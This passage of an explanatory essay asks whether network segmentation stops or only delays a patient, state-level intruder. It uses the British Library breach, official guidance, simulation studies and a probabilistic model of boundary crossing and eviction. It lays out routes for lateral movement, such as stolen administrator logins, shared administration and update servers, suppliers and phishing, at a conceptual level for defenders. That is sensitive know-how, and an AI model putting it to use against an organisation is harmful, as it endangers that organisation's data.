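# Does network segmentation stop a patient intruder or only slow one down?

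## What is network segmentation, and what would it mean for it to stop an intruder?

Network segmentation divides an organisation's computer network into segments and restricts the traffic between them. For example, a laptop in the sales segment may reach the mail server and the printers, while a rule blocks it from the payroll database. Many organisations go further and build compartments, which can cover accounts, encryption keys, premises and people as well as machines, so that access to one compartment gives no access to another. The controls between two segments or compartments form a boundary.

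Organisations build boundaries mainly to limit break-ins, though boundaries also limit the damage from software faults and careless staff. Security specialists broadly agree that boundaries make an intruder's work harder. They disagree about how much this helps against an advanced persistent threat, the trade's term for an intruder with skill, money and months to spend, often a state intelligence service. Some argue that boundaries limit the loss even when such an intruder keeps access for a long time. Others argue that the intruder eventually crosses every boundary, so segmentation only delays the loss.

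### A break-in at the British Library

An outsider was on the network of the British Library, the UK's national library, at 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October 2023 and was moving around it by 23:32, according to the library's report, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024). The attack was by Rhysida, a ransomware gang, which steals and encrypts data and demands payment. Investigators could not be certain how the gang got in, because it had wrecked servers and covered its tracks, but they thought it had most likely used a stolen login with administrator rights. The first sign of the gang was on a server that contractors and IT staff used for remote work. That server accepted a password without any second proof of identity.

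The first machine or account an intruder controls is called a foothold. Moving from there to other machines, accounts and segments is called lateral movement. This met some resistance at the Library, where monitoring software blocked suspicious activity at 00:21. Staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account later that day. At 01:30 on Saturday, about 440 gigabytes of data left the Library's network. At 07:35 a member of the technology team could not get onto the network, and the Library discovered the intrusion.

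Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. At the Library it was about 56 hours, counted from the first trace of the gang, though the Library thinks the gang probably got in at least three days before discovery. Either figure is short for a patient intrusion. CrowdStrike's *What is Lateral Movement?* points out that the theft may come weeks or months after the entry. An intruder who can wait that long has standing access, which they can keep and use again at will. Ending that access requires eviction, which means removing everything the intruder holds, including stolen credentials and hidden ways back in. A password reset is seldom enough. For example, an intruder may achieve domain compromise, which is control of the central directory that decides who may log in to an organisation's Windows machines. They can then forge a login ticket that CrowdStrike describes as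 valid indefinitely, even after a reset.

The gang copied about 600 gigabytes, just under half a million documents. It took roughly 60% by copying the finance, technology and personnel teams' drives wholesale. It found the other 40% by searching the network for file and folder names containing words such as "passport" and "confidential". The gang also used the Library's own administration tools to copy 22 databases. The Library blames the design of its old network, which gave the attackers wider access than a modern design would have.

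Suppose the Library had divided the same network before the attack. A contractor's login would open only the few servers that the contractor maintains. The finance drives would sit in a segment that accepts connections only from finance machines, and the personnel drives would sit in another. The gang's search for "passport" would find only files in the segment it had reached. To enter each further segment, the gang would need another login or software flaw. Each successful move over a boundary is a crossing. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the same contrast in general terms. A traditional network may put every server in a data centre into one segment, within reach of any captured laptop, whereas a finely divided one lets each server connect only to the servers it needs for its work.

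Some of the Library's systems and data were already partly separated from the rest. Email and payroll ran on outside cloud services and kept working. A copy of the electoral register had stronger encryption than the other databases, and the Library believes it was not compromised. The Library's view that segmentation would have reduced the damage is an informed judgement made after the event, and nobody can test it by rerunning the attack on a segmented network. If the stolen login did carry administrator rights, it might have given the intruder access to several segments at once.

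The rebuilt network's design includes segmentation, on the reasoning that no perimeter is entirely secure. Under this principle, called "assume breach", designers and testers assume that an intruder is already inside. It is now official doctrine in the United States, where CISA tells federal agencies to presume that their networks are already compromised.

### Kinds of boundary, from weak to strong

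A traffic rule is the weakest kind of segmentation. A firewall or router between two segments allows some connections and blocks the rest, traditionally based on network addresses. Newer designs, called "zero trust", also check the user, device and time. They may admit an employee on a known machine during office hours but block the same login from an unknown machine abroad late at night. Both kinds of rule have to let ordinary work through, and an intruder using a permitted machine and a valid login looks much like an employee doing that work.

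If each segment has its own accounts and administrators, an intruder also needs credentials that work in that segment. When the people who run the finance servers use logins that work nowhere else, an intruder who captures a machine in another segment won't find a login there that works on the finance servers. In 2023 a CISA red team, testers who attack an organisation with permission and imitate a real adversary, took over one whole section of a federal agency's network. It lacked the credentials to move from there into the Windows section, so it got in by phishing instead. Separate accounts protect a segment only as well as the systems it shares with others are protected. A shared control system is a login, administration, storage or software-delivery system that serves several segments, and an intruder who captures it can get into all of them. Segmentation can itself create such a system.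 *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends managing segments from a central controller and warns that the controller can become a priority target.

Separate encryption keys work differently because they protect data that the intruder has already reached. An intruder who copies an encrypted database can't read it without the key, but this protection works only if the key is stored elsewhere. A program that decrypts records for staff needs access to the key, and an intruder who controls that program may be able to read the records without stealing the key.

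A physically separate network has no connection to the rest, so an intruder cannot control it remotely over a wire, but people still need to carry things in and out. *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (The Register, 2016) reports that Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a 2016 conference that removable media such as memory sticks are particularly useful for attacking such networks. The reporter cited Stuxnet, the malware that hit Iran's nuclear programme.

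Separate staff are the most expensive boundary and, for some secrets, the only effective one. People who work in one compartment have no access to another and do not know what is in it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, makes compartments the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. It sets out five levels of protection to match five levels of adversary. Such an insight can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which a firewall cannot prevent.

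The ranking is rough because organisations combine these boundaries, and people's working habits can make a strong one ineffective. An isolated network whose administrators bring in files from the office every week may be easier to enter than a connected network with well-managed accounts.

### Three things "stop" can mean

For a boundary, "stopping" an intruder could mean at least three different outcomes, and an observer could check each of them.

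*Denial* means that the intruder never reaches the target while it is still valuable. Checking this requires a date when the target loses its value, such as the day a product ships or a password expires. *Delay* means that the intruder reaches the target, but later than on an undivided network. It is measured in days or months. *Containment* means that the intruder reaches some compartments and not others. It is measured by counting what the intruder had got into before being evicted.

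*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines terms for these differences. To "negate" an attack is to ensure that it does not even partially succeed. To "delay" it is to let the adversary succeed, but outside the intended period. To "contain" it is to limit it to fewer resources than the adversary planned to affect, and to "exert" is to make the adversary spend more effort or resources. The handbook groups delay, contain and exert under the heading "impede" and puts negate under a different one.

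After its 2023 exercise, CISA urged organisations to use robust segmentation "to impede lateral movement across the network". In NIST's sense of "impede", this means segmentation can contain intruders, delay them and make them spend more effort, but not block them completely. The White House budget office was similarly careful in 2022 when it told agencies to isolate their systems so that an adversary "cannot easily move laterally", a phrase that CISA repeats. NIST's tables list the effects a control could have on an adversary, but NIST states that they cannot show how strong those effects would be on any real adversary.

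Other official writing does not keep these outcomes separate. The NSA describes the 2013 breach of a large American retailer, in which criminals stole a login from a heating and air-conditioning contractor, got from there to the shops' payment tills and took the details of about 40 million cards. Citing public reports, the agency writes that dividing the network into large segments "could have prevented this", which is a claim of denial. It then writes that finer divisions between the tills "might have limited the impact", which is a claim of containment. Both claims may be right, but evidence for one would not establish the other.

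### The two positions

The argument that segmentation can stop an intruder, rather than only slow one down, is that it makes the intruder break in again for each part of the network. On an undivided network, an intruder who gets in can reach everything else with little further effort; at the British Library, a single search could collect files from across the organisation. On a segmented network, the next boundary may require a different login, a different flaw or a different person to deceive, and each attempt is another chance for somebody to notice. CISA argues that smaller segments are also easier to watch. NIST points out that an adversary facing extra defences may have to use up techniques it was saving for better targets, or may give up part-way. These pressures apply even to a patient state intelligence service, which has a limited budget and other things to steal. If defenders discover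 the intruder in time, it never reaches whatever lies behind the remaining boundaries.

Sceptics point out that departments need connections to do their work. They exchange files, backups and software updates and share administrators, and each of these links gives an intruder a way through. The ways through also change from week to week, for example when a supplier needs weekend access, somebody leaves a password in a script, or a temporary exception outlasts its purpose. Defenders have to keep every path secure all the time, because an intruder needs only one lapse and, while undetected, loses little by continuing to look. On this view, ten boundaries only delay an intruder for longer than one would, and a shared control system may shorten even that delay.

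Both sides of this question can quote Rob Joyce's talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016). He gave it at the USENIX Enigma security conference in San Francisco on 27 January 2016, when he was chief of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. He divided an operation into six steps: reconnaissance, first entry, persistence, installing tools, lateral movement, and collecting the data and getting it out. He said an intruder rarely lands in the right place. Ferran (2016) reported for ABC News, in *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*, that nothing frustrated Joyce's teams more than to be inside, know where the target was, and "not have a path to get over to find that". Joyce advised his audience to segment their networks, and The Register lists unsegmented networks among the simple failings he was amazed to keep finding.

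Yet the NSA's hacker chief also said, "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in." Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* gives the example of a supplier who asks a customer to open the network for a weekend to repair a device. He advised refusing, because attackers are waiting for that kind of opening. He also described NSA testers who returned to a network after two years and found the flaws from their first report still unfixed.

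Joyce's remarks can largely be reconciled because, in most of the reports, the hackers wait to get in and become frustrated once they are inside and find no route onward. But the fuller quotation in SecurityWeek's *NSA's Rob Joyce Explains 'Sand and Friction' Security Strategy* has the hackers waiting for a chance "to finish the mission", which would cover inner boundaries too. The reports give no count of operations that ended because a path was missing, and a frustrated team may have given up or tried again later. Joyce is a rare witness from the attacking side, and his testimony is good evidence that segmentation delays a first-rate intruder, but it only suggests that segmentation can stop one.

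Much of the disagreement, then, is about which outcome segmentation should achieve. Those who recommend it mostly mean containment, while those who doubt it mean denial. A sceptic can accept that the British Library would have lost fewer drives if its network had been divided, and still expect a foreign intelligence service that wants one particular file to get it within a year. The value of containment depends on how an organisation's valuable data is distributed. For a library with half a million documents, losing a tenth of them is far better than losing them all. An AI developer's most valuable possession may be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If an intruder gets into only one compartment out of ten but the weights are there, protecting the other nine does little to reduce the loss.

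## How does an intruder get from one segment to the next?

Every link that carries work between segments depends on trust in a machine, a login, a supplier or a person. An intruder who takes over whichever of these is trusted can often cross the boundary without breaking it. The routes fall into nine rough classes, which an intruder can combine.

### Traffic, logins and administration servers

The simplest route is a connection that the rules already allow. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026) describes a network where a firewall lets only one machine reach a sensitive server. That machine belongs to Alice, an administrator. Bob, a malicious colleague, cannot reach the server, but his machine can exchange traffic with Alice's. He sends her a deceptive email that installs a back door. He then runs his own program on her machine and connects to the server from there. The firewall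 rule refers to the address of Alice's machine, so Bob's program gets the same access as Alice's programs.

Bajaber and colleagues call this ambient trust, meaning that every program on a permitted machine inherits that machine's access. They argue that systems with policies about users and roles have the same weakness, because the network still enforces rules about addresses. Their system, NetZone, attaches a list of permitted destinations to each program's traffic. Traffic from Bob's program would carry Bob's list even on Alice's machine, so a switch would block it before it reached the server. In their tests, the check added about 140 billionths of a second. NetZone needs special switches and extra software in every machine's operating system, and an intruder with full control of a machine might tamper with that software.

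Without a measure like this, an organisation can close the route only by removing the connection, which also stops the work that needs it. Separate accounts help if the server requires a login that the intruder can't get from Alice's machine. The network's logs record the crossing as an allowed connection from an allowed machine. Defenders may notice that it happened at an odd hour or moved an unusual amount of data, but only records from Alice's machine would show which program made the connection.

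An intruder can also cross a boundary with a login that works on both sides. *Securing Sideways* (Schroder and Park, 2025) explains how this arises in offices that use Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory for Windows machines. By default, the directory lets any user log in to any machine. When a helpdesk administrator logs in to an employee's laptop to install a program, Windows keeps a copy of the administrator's credentials to make the next login faster. An intruder who controls the laptop can take that copy. A firewall does little to stop this, because the stolen login travels over connections that administrators use every day.

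Separate accounts close this route. Schroder and Park recommend dividing machines and accounts into three tiers. Laptops, phones and printers go in the bottom tier, shared servers in the middle, and the directory and the machines that manage it at the top. Someone who works in all three tiers has a separate account for each, with its own password and second proof of identity, and the directory rejects lower-tier accounts on higher-tier machines. Schroder and Park support this recommendation with a worked attack on a sample network, but they do not measure how often tiering stops real intruders.

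Tiering also makes an intruder's move between segments easier to detect. No normal task on a tiered network requires logging in to a file server's operating system with an ordinary laptop account, so any attempt to do so is suspicious in itself. Without tiering, the intruder's move appears as a successful login by a real employee, unusual only in its time or place.

Some servers have to reach every segment because they install patches, make backups or manage accounts, so an intruder who captures one can use it to move between segments. Tiering only partly closes this route. The directory in the top tier has to update accounts in the lower two, so an intruder who captures it can create a working account in any tier, as Schroder and Park acknowledge. Traffic rules cannot close the route either, since they have to allow the administration server's traffic. An organisation can give its most valuable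 segment its own directory and administration servers, but then it has to run two sets of these systems. The intruder is hard to detect because the malicious commands come from the same server as the legitimate ones. To find them, defenders would need to match each command to a named administrator and an approved job.

### Storage, updates and suppliers

Two segments with no direct connection may still share a drive. An intruder in one segment can read what the other has stored there, or alter a document or script that somebody in the other segment later opens. A firewall between the segments records nothing unusual, since each side connects only to the storage. Giving each segment its own storage closes this route. If they share storage but use separate encryption keys, the intruder can't read the other segment's files but may still be able to delete or damage them. Any trace is in the storage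 system's own records, such as a change to a file by an account that does not normally use it.

Software updates cross boundaries by design. One update server may serve machines in every segment, and the programs it delivers often run with extensive rights. If an intruder alters an update at its source, the organisation itself carries the altered program across its boundaries. Digital signatures show only that an update has not changed since its maker signed it, so they do not protect against an intruder who altered it before then. Physical separation does not close this route if staff carry the same updates in by hand.

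Organisations can make this route harder to use by trying each update on a few machines first, or by updating segments on different days. A hidden function that stays inactive during the trial will still get through. Each machine's record of the installation looks normal, so the program's later behaviour, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address, is a better clue.

Suppliers who log in remotely create a similar risk. The criminals in the American retail breach used a heating contractor's login. Traffic rules can help more here than against a bad update, because a heating contractor needs to reach very few machines. A supplier's login outside the hours of any agreed job is also fairly easy to spot if somebody keeps a list of jobs.

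### Through the boundary device, by hand, or from outside

A firewall is a computer, and its software has flaws. An intruder who takes control of it can change the rules or watch the traffic, and if the firewall joins ten segments, the boundaries between all ten fail together. Patching helps, but organisations cannot patch everything at once. The US National Vulnerability Database added close to 50,000 new flaws in 2025, according to *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026), and many attacks still use flaws for which a patch has long existed.

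Separate accounts inside each segment still give some protection after the firewall fails, and physically separating the segments removes the firewall between them. Defenders can't rely on logs kept on a compromised firewall. They need to store copies elsewhere and regularly compare the live rules with the approved ones.

An intruder can cross a boundary through people, even where no cable connects the two sides. An engineer may carry a file into an isolated network on a memory stick, or a helpdesk employee may reset a password for a caller with a convincing story. Traffic rules prevent neither. Assigning separate staff to each side closes much of this route, because nobody then has access to both. A supervised transfer point, where a second person checks whatever comes in, reduces the remaining risk. Network logs record little of such a crossing, so investigators have to rely on helpdesk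 records, a machine's list of the devices it has connected to, or the employee's memory.

An intruder who meets a strong inner boundary can go back outside and break directly into the target segment. The CISA red team of 2023 turned to phishing in this way when it lacked the credentials to move between segments. The first foothold still helps, because the intruder can use it to learn who works in the target segment and how their colleagues write to them. This route bypasses the controls between the two segments. Closing it would require cutting the target segment off from email, the web and every other link to the outside. Defenders see what looks like a new attack on the perimeter and may not connect it with the earlier one.

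### Nine boundaries and one obstacle

Suppose a network has ten segments in a row, each with 100 machines, and a firewall between each segment and the next. Staff machines are in the first segment and the most valuable files are in the tenth. Each firewall allows only an administration link from one machine in the segment before it to one machine in the segment after it. An auditor looking at a diagram of this network would count nine boundaries between the staff and the files.

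One team looks after all 1,000 machines, and every machine accepts that team's administrator login. An intruder with a foothold on the machine to the left of the first firewall waits until an administrator logs in there to fix something, and captures the login. The intruder uses it to enter the second segment, then logs in to the machine that links to the third, and continues along the row. Getting the login is the only obstacle, because the same login works for all nine crossings. The later crossings still take time and leave traces, so the firewalls have some value.

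If three teams of administrators each have a login that works only in their own segments, the intruder needs three logins. With ten teams, the intruder needs nine, one for each segment after the first. The network diagram looks the same in every case.

| Administrator logins | Boundaries on the drawing | Captures the intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| One login for all ten segments | 9 | 1 |
| Three logins, for segments 1–4, 5–8 and 9–10 | 9 | 3 |
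| Ten logins, all from one directory | 9 | 1 (the directory) |
| Ten logins from ten separate directories | 9 | 9 |

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, describe a recurring mistake in which designers assume that separate network segments are also separate areas of trust. Services in several segments may accept credentials from the same issuer (the system that creates them), and an intruder who captures that issuer can make credentials for all of those services. Giving each service its own identity does not prevent this if one authority issues all the identities. Conversely, services within a single segment may rely on separate issuers, which creates obstacles that a drawing of the network would not show.

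To count obstacles correctly, a defender has to list every route to the target, count what the intruder must capture on each, and use the lowest count. Even the count of nine in the last row may be too high, because one flaw may open all nine firewalls if they are the same model, and one well-made deception may work on several administrators.

### How boundaries wear away

Separate segments tend to become connected over time. A project team asks for a connection between two segments to move some data, and nobody removes it afterward. A contractor leaves, but the account stays active. An administrator covering for a sick colleague gets the login for a second segment and keeps it. People quickly complain about a missing connection because it stops their work, but an unneeded one causes no trouble until an intruder finds it. Traditional segment rules are also static, and CISA notes that people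 create and manage them by hand, so somebody has to remember to delete them.

A few forgotten connections can let an intruder reach every segment. Suppose ten segments start with no connections between them, and staff open one temporary link a month but forget to close one in four. After three years, nine forgotten links remain, which can be enough to join all ten segments. Forgotten permissions build up in the same way. Schroder and Park list cleaning them up among the drawbacks of tiering, because administrators must first review all groups and users for permissions that would let somebody jump between tiers.

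Network diagrams, which an engineer usually draws when designing the network, tend to show firewalls and cables but not logins, shared drives or update servers. Yet according to *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026), organisations usually judge their segmentation from diagrams, policy reviews or expert opinion. Dube instead proposes trying to connect randomly chosen pairs of machines and reporting the share that cannot connect, which Dube calls "segmentedness". Testing 97 pairs is enough to estimate this share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, however large the network is.

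The test measures the actual network rather than a diagram of it, but it would not reveal the shared login in the row of ten segments. About 90% of the machine pairs there cannot connect directly, whether there is one administrator login or ten. Adding a single administration server that connects to all 1,000 machines lowers segmentedness only from 90.1% to 89.9%, although it puts every machine within two steps of every other.

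Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores movement in several steps. An earlier measure that Dube reviews covers an intruder's movement through a chosen number of steps, so it represents a patient intruder better. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate how easily an intruder could abuse each connection.

### What simulations have measured

Researchers can't attack the same real network hundreds of times under different layouts, so they often measure the effects of segmentation in simulations. In a 2017 MIT Lincoln Laboratory study, *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues simulated a network of 250 machines in six layouts. One was undivided, one had four segments matching the organisation's main functions, and four had finer divisions. The attacker broke into a machine and spread from it, putting machines out of action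 until the defender cleaned them. The team ran the simulation 1,500 times, for up to 30 simulated days.

Machines were available 85.2% of the time on average on the undivided network and 96.8% of the time on the network with four segments. A task that should have taken three days ran about nine days late on the undivided network and about nine hours late on the divided one. Many runs of the undivided network reached the 30-day limit before the task finished, so the real gap may be wider.

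Dividing the network more finely did not reliably improve results. The best of the four finer layouts reached 97.2%, but two of them averaged slightly below the undivided network. In some layouts, the runs split into attacks that stopped at the outer layer of ordinary machines and did little harm, and attacks that got past it and did noticeably more. Wagner and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen layout can make security worse.

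These figures describe outages. In the model, the defender undoes the harm by cleaning the machine, but an intruder who has copied a file keeps the copy. High availability is therefore little evidence that files are safe from theft.

*Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*, a later paper by Wagner, Şahin and colleagues, comes closer to modeling a patient intruder. A program searched for good network layouts and scored each by the share of time an attacker was inside the average segment. The team took its rates from published data where it could. A typical piece of software developed a new flaw every 65 days, and attackers needed about five days to build an exploit and another five to use it. At the start, the defender patched about once every 30 days and cleaned out a segment once a year, roughly the average time one state-backed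 group had stayed in its victims' networks.

An attacker was inside the undivided network 67% of the time. When the program optimized only for security, it created nine segments and cut the figure to 16.5%. When it also had to limit cost and disruption, it created fewer segments but put some of them several steps from the internet, and the figure fell to 13%. The extra steps helped because the attacker had to wait for a new flaw at each one. The program could also remove connections to the internet, which may account for part of the gain.

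Even 13% amounts to about 47 days a year, which may be plenty of time for a theft. A bigger problem is that Wagner and colleagues treat the flaws in different programs as independent and give the attacker no other way across, such as a stolen login or an administration server that reaches every segment. The model therefore assumes that each boundary is a separate obstacle, which isn't true when segments share a login, as in the row of ten segments. Its results would be too optimistic for such a network.

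Della Penna and colleagues built a simulation, which can cover a whole year, where an attacker who steals credentials from one machine can move more easily to its neighbours. An attacker who has prepared a hidden way back keeps access even after the defender patches the machine. They used the simulation to compare patching policies and found that defenders should consider which machines matter most as well as how severe each flaw is. They did not compare a divided network with an undivided one.

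Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, using attack graphs, which map the sequences of steps an attacker could take. They report improvements of 60% to 90% in exposure and in resistance to attack. One of the four authors worked for the company ditno. Part of the result is also nearly true by definition, because exposure here means how connected and reachable the machines are, and segmentation removes connections.

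Taipale and Lainio model shared credentials. They divided 32 connected services from a train-ticket booking system among one to six separate issuers. Some services could create credentials for others, so capturing one exposed those that depended on it. With more issuers, these chains were shorter and the expected damage was up to 36% lower than with one. Each crossing also adds a delay for legitimate users. On slower connections, where the delay was longer, the designs that met the speed limit had fewer issuers, and a more cautious estimate of the damage fell by less than 10%.

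The researchers chose the probabilities of capture themselves, so the 36% is not a forecast for any real network. They also assumed in this test that no issuer could be captured. They reason that if every issuer were equally likely to be captured, adding more issuers would not change the estimated average loss from captured issuers, although partial losses would become more common and total losses rarer.

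## When does delay turn into a limit on what is lost?

A delay limits the loss only if defenders use the extra time to find and remove the intruder. Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) defines a system as secure if P > D + R. Protection time, P, is how long the defences hold an attacker up. Detection time, D, runs from the start of the attack until somebody notices it. Response time, R, runs from then until somebody stops it.

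Schwartau illustrates the formula with a robbery at a jewellery shop. The alarm takes one second to register the break-in, and the robbers expect the police two minutes later. If the window gives no protection, the robbers have 121 seconds with the jewels. Glass that withstood a hammer for longer than that would satisfy the formula, even if it eventually broke. Schwartau argued in Times Higher Education that staff should work on speeding up detection and response, because they can time both but cannot measure how strong a wall is.

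Quick detection doesn't help if nobody responds. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014, told ground control about it and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not fly before 8 a.m.

*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, applies similar reasoning to buildings but counts only the delay after the first alarm. It adds up the time an intruder needs to get through the remaining barriers and matches the total to the time the guards need to arrive.

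On a network, the boundaries provide the protection time. Suppose three boundaries each delay an intruder for exactly 60 days, so P is 180 days, and defenders need 20 days to respond once they notice the intruder. If they notice on day 150, they finish responding ten days before the intruder would get through the last boundary, and they prevent the theft. If they don't notice until day 170, they finish ten days too late, and the boundaries have only postponed the theft.

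Real values for these times are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware in a public database of breaches, but only five had an exact figure for the time until data left the network. In the four that allow a comparison, the data left before anybody noticed. This is weak evidence that defenders are usually too late, because if they remove an intruder in time, there is no theft to record.

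### A race at every boundary

Schwartau's formula treats the three times as fixed, but an intruder may cross one boundary in a day and then spend a year stuck at the next. A small model can replace the fixed times with chances. The intruder crosses boundaries at a rate *a*, so a crossing takes 1/*a* days on average. Defenders evict the intruder at a rate *b*, so eviction takes 1/*b* days on average, including both detection and response. The model makes seven assumptions:

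1. The intruder already has a foothold, and the target lies behind *k* boundaries in a row, with no way round them.
2. Every boundary is equally hard to cross.
3. An intruder who has been stuck at a boundary for 100 days is as likely to cross it tomorrow as one who arrived today.
4. The chance of eviction is also the same every day, whatever the intruder does and however far they have got.
5. Success at one boundary makes success at the next neither more nor less likely.
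6. Eviction removes all of the intruder's access at once, and until then the intruder loses no ground.
7. The loss is complete as soon as the intruder crosses the last boundary.

At each boundary, the intruder either crosses or is evicted first. In any short period, the chances of crossing and eviction are in the ratio *a* to *b*, so the chance of crossing first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). By the third and fourth assumptions, neither side carries over any progress to the next boundary, so the chance of crossing *k* boundaries in a row without being evicted is (*a*/(*a* + *b*))^*k*.

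Researchers have used similar models before. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) divides a system into zones and describes an attack as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. *Capturing the security effects of network segmentation* (Wagner, Sahin and colleagues, 2017) uses a continuous-time Markov chain.

Suppose a network has three boundaries, and each takes an intruder 60 days on average to cross. If nobody is looking for the intruder, the outcome depends only on how many crossings fit into the time available. In 120 days the expected number is two, and the chance of at least three, enough to get through all the boundaries, is 1 − *e*⁻²(1 + 2 + 2), or about 32%. In a year the expected number is about six, and the chance of getting through rises to about 94%. Without detection, then, the sceptics are right that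 the boundaries delay the intruder by some months but prevent almost nothing.

If defenders evict the intruder after 120 days on average, the rate *a* is 1/60 and *b* is 1/120, so the intruder wins each race with probability 2/3. The chance of reaching the target is then 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 30%. If eviction takes 30 days on average, the chance of winning each race falls to 1/3 and that of reaching the target to 1/27, or about 4%. Unlimited patience doesn't improve these odds, because the intruder can keep trying only until defenders remove them.

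The formula contains an exact answer to when delay becomes a limit. If *b* is zero, the intruder wins every race eventually, and adding boundaries only makes the theft later. If *b* is above zero, every added boundary multiplies the chance of theft by a number smaller than one. How much smaller depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. An intruder who crosses a boundary in six days on average, against defenders who need twelve, has the same 30% chance as one who needs 60 days against defenders who need 120. (Whether automated attackers will be that much faster is a separate matter.)

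Faster eviction can also replace several boundaries. An organisation that evicts intruders after 120 days would need eight boundaries in a row to reduce the chance to 4%, while one that evicts them after 30 days would need three.

Boundaries also disrupt people's work. McBride and Mitchell, in *Enhanced Dynamic Cyber Zone Defense*, simulated a network of 2,048 machines at Sandia National Laboratories. Software put machines into zones when their users needed to work together and removed them from zones they had not used lately. Smaller zones were safer but interrupted people more often, especially where new collaborations started every day. Varying the maximum zone size between 25 and 500 machines changed a given machine's chance of being compromised by about 15 percentage points when boundaries were tight, but by only about 5 when they were leaky.

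### When the intruder comes back

After an eviction, a state intelligence service can start another campaign. If each campaign starts from nothing and has the same chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is one minus the chance that all five fail. That is about 83% with eviction at 120 days (1 − (19/27)⁵) and about 17% with eviction at 30 days (1 − (26/27)⁵).

Repeated campaigns undo much of the benefit that eviction seemed to give. The intruder has better than even odds after two campaigns at 120 days, and after nineteen at 30 days. With enough campaigns, both chances approach certainty, so eviction only delays the theft of a secret that never loses its value. Eviction limits what is lost if the secret expires before the intruder reaches it, or if the intruder loses interest or runs out of money or unused software flaws.

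The time between campaigns therefore also matters. In the model, the average campaign ends, in theft or eviction, after about 84 days with the slower eviction and about 29 days with the faster one. If the intruder could get back in the next day, five campaigns at the faster rate would take less than five months. A defender who evicts quickly but leaves the original way in open has mostly made the intruder repeat the first step. If each new foothold takes half a year to obtain, the same five campaigns take more than two years.

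### Ten compartments side by side

Three boundaries in a row protect a single target. Many organisations also divide their data among side-by-side compartments, each one boundary crossing away from the intruder's foothold. Suppose there are ten compartments and the intruder breaks into them one at a time, taking an average of 60 days for each.

An intruder who goes undetected for a year breaches about six of the ten compartments. With eviction at 120 days, the expected number is about two (2/3 for the first compartment, plus 4/9 for the second, 8/27 for the third and so on), and the chance of losing all ten before eviction is under 2%. With eviction at 30 days, the expected number is about 0.5. Segmentation combined with eviction therefore contains the intruder much better than the figures for a single target suggest.

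An intruder who knows which compartment holds the most valuable data will go there first, and has a 67% chance of getting it before being evicted at 120 days. If the intruder is evicted at 30 days, the chance is still 33%. An organisation with one especially valuable secret therefore has to put it behind several boundaries in a row.

These figures all depend on the fifth assumption, which fails if the compartments share an administrator's login. The row of ten segments shared one, so an intruder who captured it would take all ten. The organisation may not know whether such a login exists. If there is a 20% chance that one exists and that the intruder finds it, and the three boundaries otherwise work as intended, the chance of theft with eviction at 120 days is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8/27, or about 44% instead of 30%. This assumes the intruder captures the login before any eviction. If capturing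 it is as hard as one crossing, the figure is about 37%.

| Average time to eviction | Target behind three boundaries, one campaign | The same, with a 20% chance of a shared failure | The same, over five campaigns without a shared failure | Compartments lost out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eviction for a year | 94% | 95% | – | about 6 |
| 120 days | 30% | 44% | 83% | about 2 |
| 30 days | 4% | 23% | 17% | about 0.5 |

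The shared failure increases the chance of theft most, in relative terms, where the defence is otherwise good. With eviction at 30 days, it raises that chance from 4% to 23%. Adding boundaries or evicting intruders faster cannot then bring the figure below 20%, because in one case out of five the boundaries do not delay the intruder at all. An organisation in that position would do better to look for the shared login.

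Crossings can also depend on one another in less obvious ways. *ADAPTD* (2026), a model of defenders who block and evict intruders across subnetworks, found that 58% of its example attack procedures for lateral movement also appear among those for first entry. These shared examples cover 89% of lateral-movement techniques. *ADAPTD* uses this overlap to justify treating each move into a new subnetwork as a fresh break-in, much as the crossing model does. But the overlap also suggests that whatever got the intruder through one boundary may well work at the next, which would make the second crossing easier than the first.

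### Renewal against an intruder who moves around

The crossing model assumes that an eviction clears the whole network. Cryptographers have studied a harder situation, in which the intruder keeps losing some machines and gaining others and is always present somewhere. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes a network that works in rounds. In every round, the attacker infects more machines while defenders detect infected ones at the same rate. Every machine may be infected over time, but the attacker controls only a limited fraction of them in any single round. Ostrovsky and Yung showed that such a network can still compute correctly if it does enough redundant work.

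*Proactive Secret Sharing*, a 1995 conference paper by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, applies this idea to keeping a secret. It builds on Adi Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret among several servers so that a certain number of shares reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Shamir's method is weak against a patient intruder, who has the secret's whole lifetime to collect enough shares, one server at a time.

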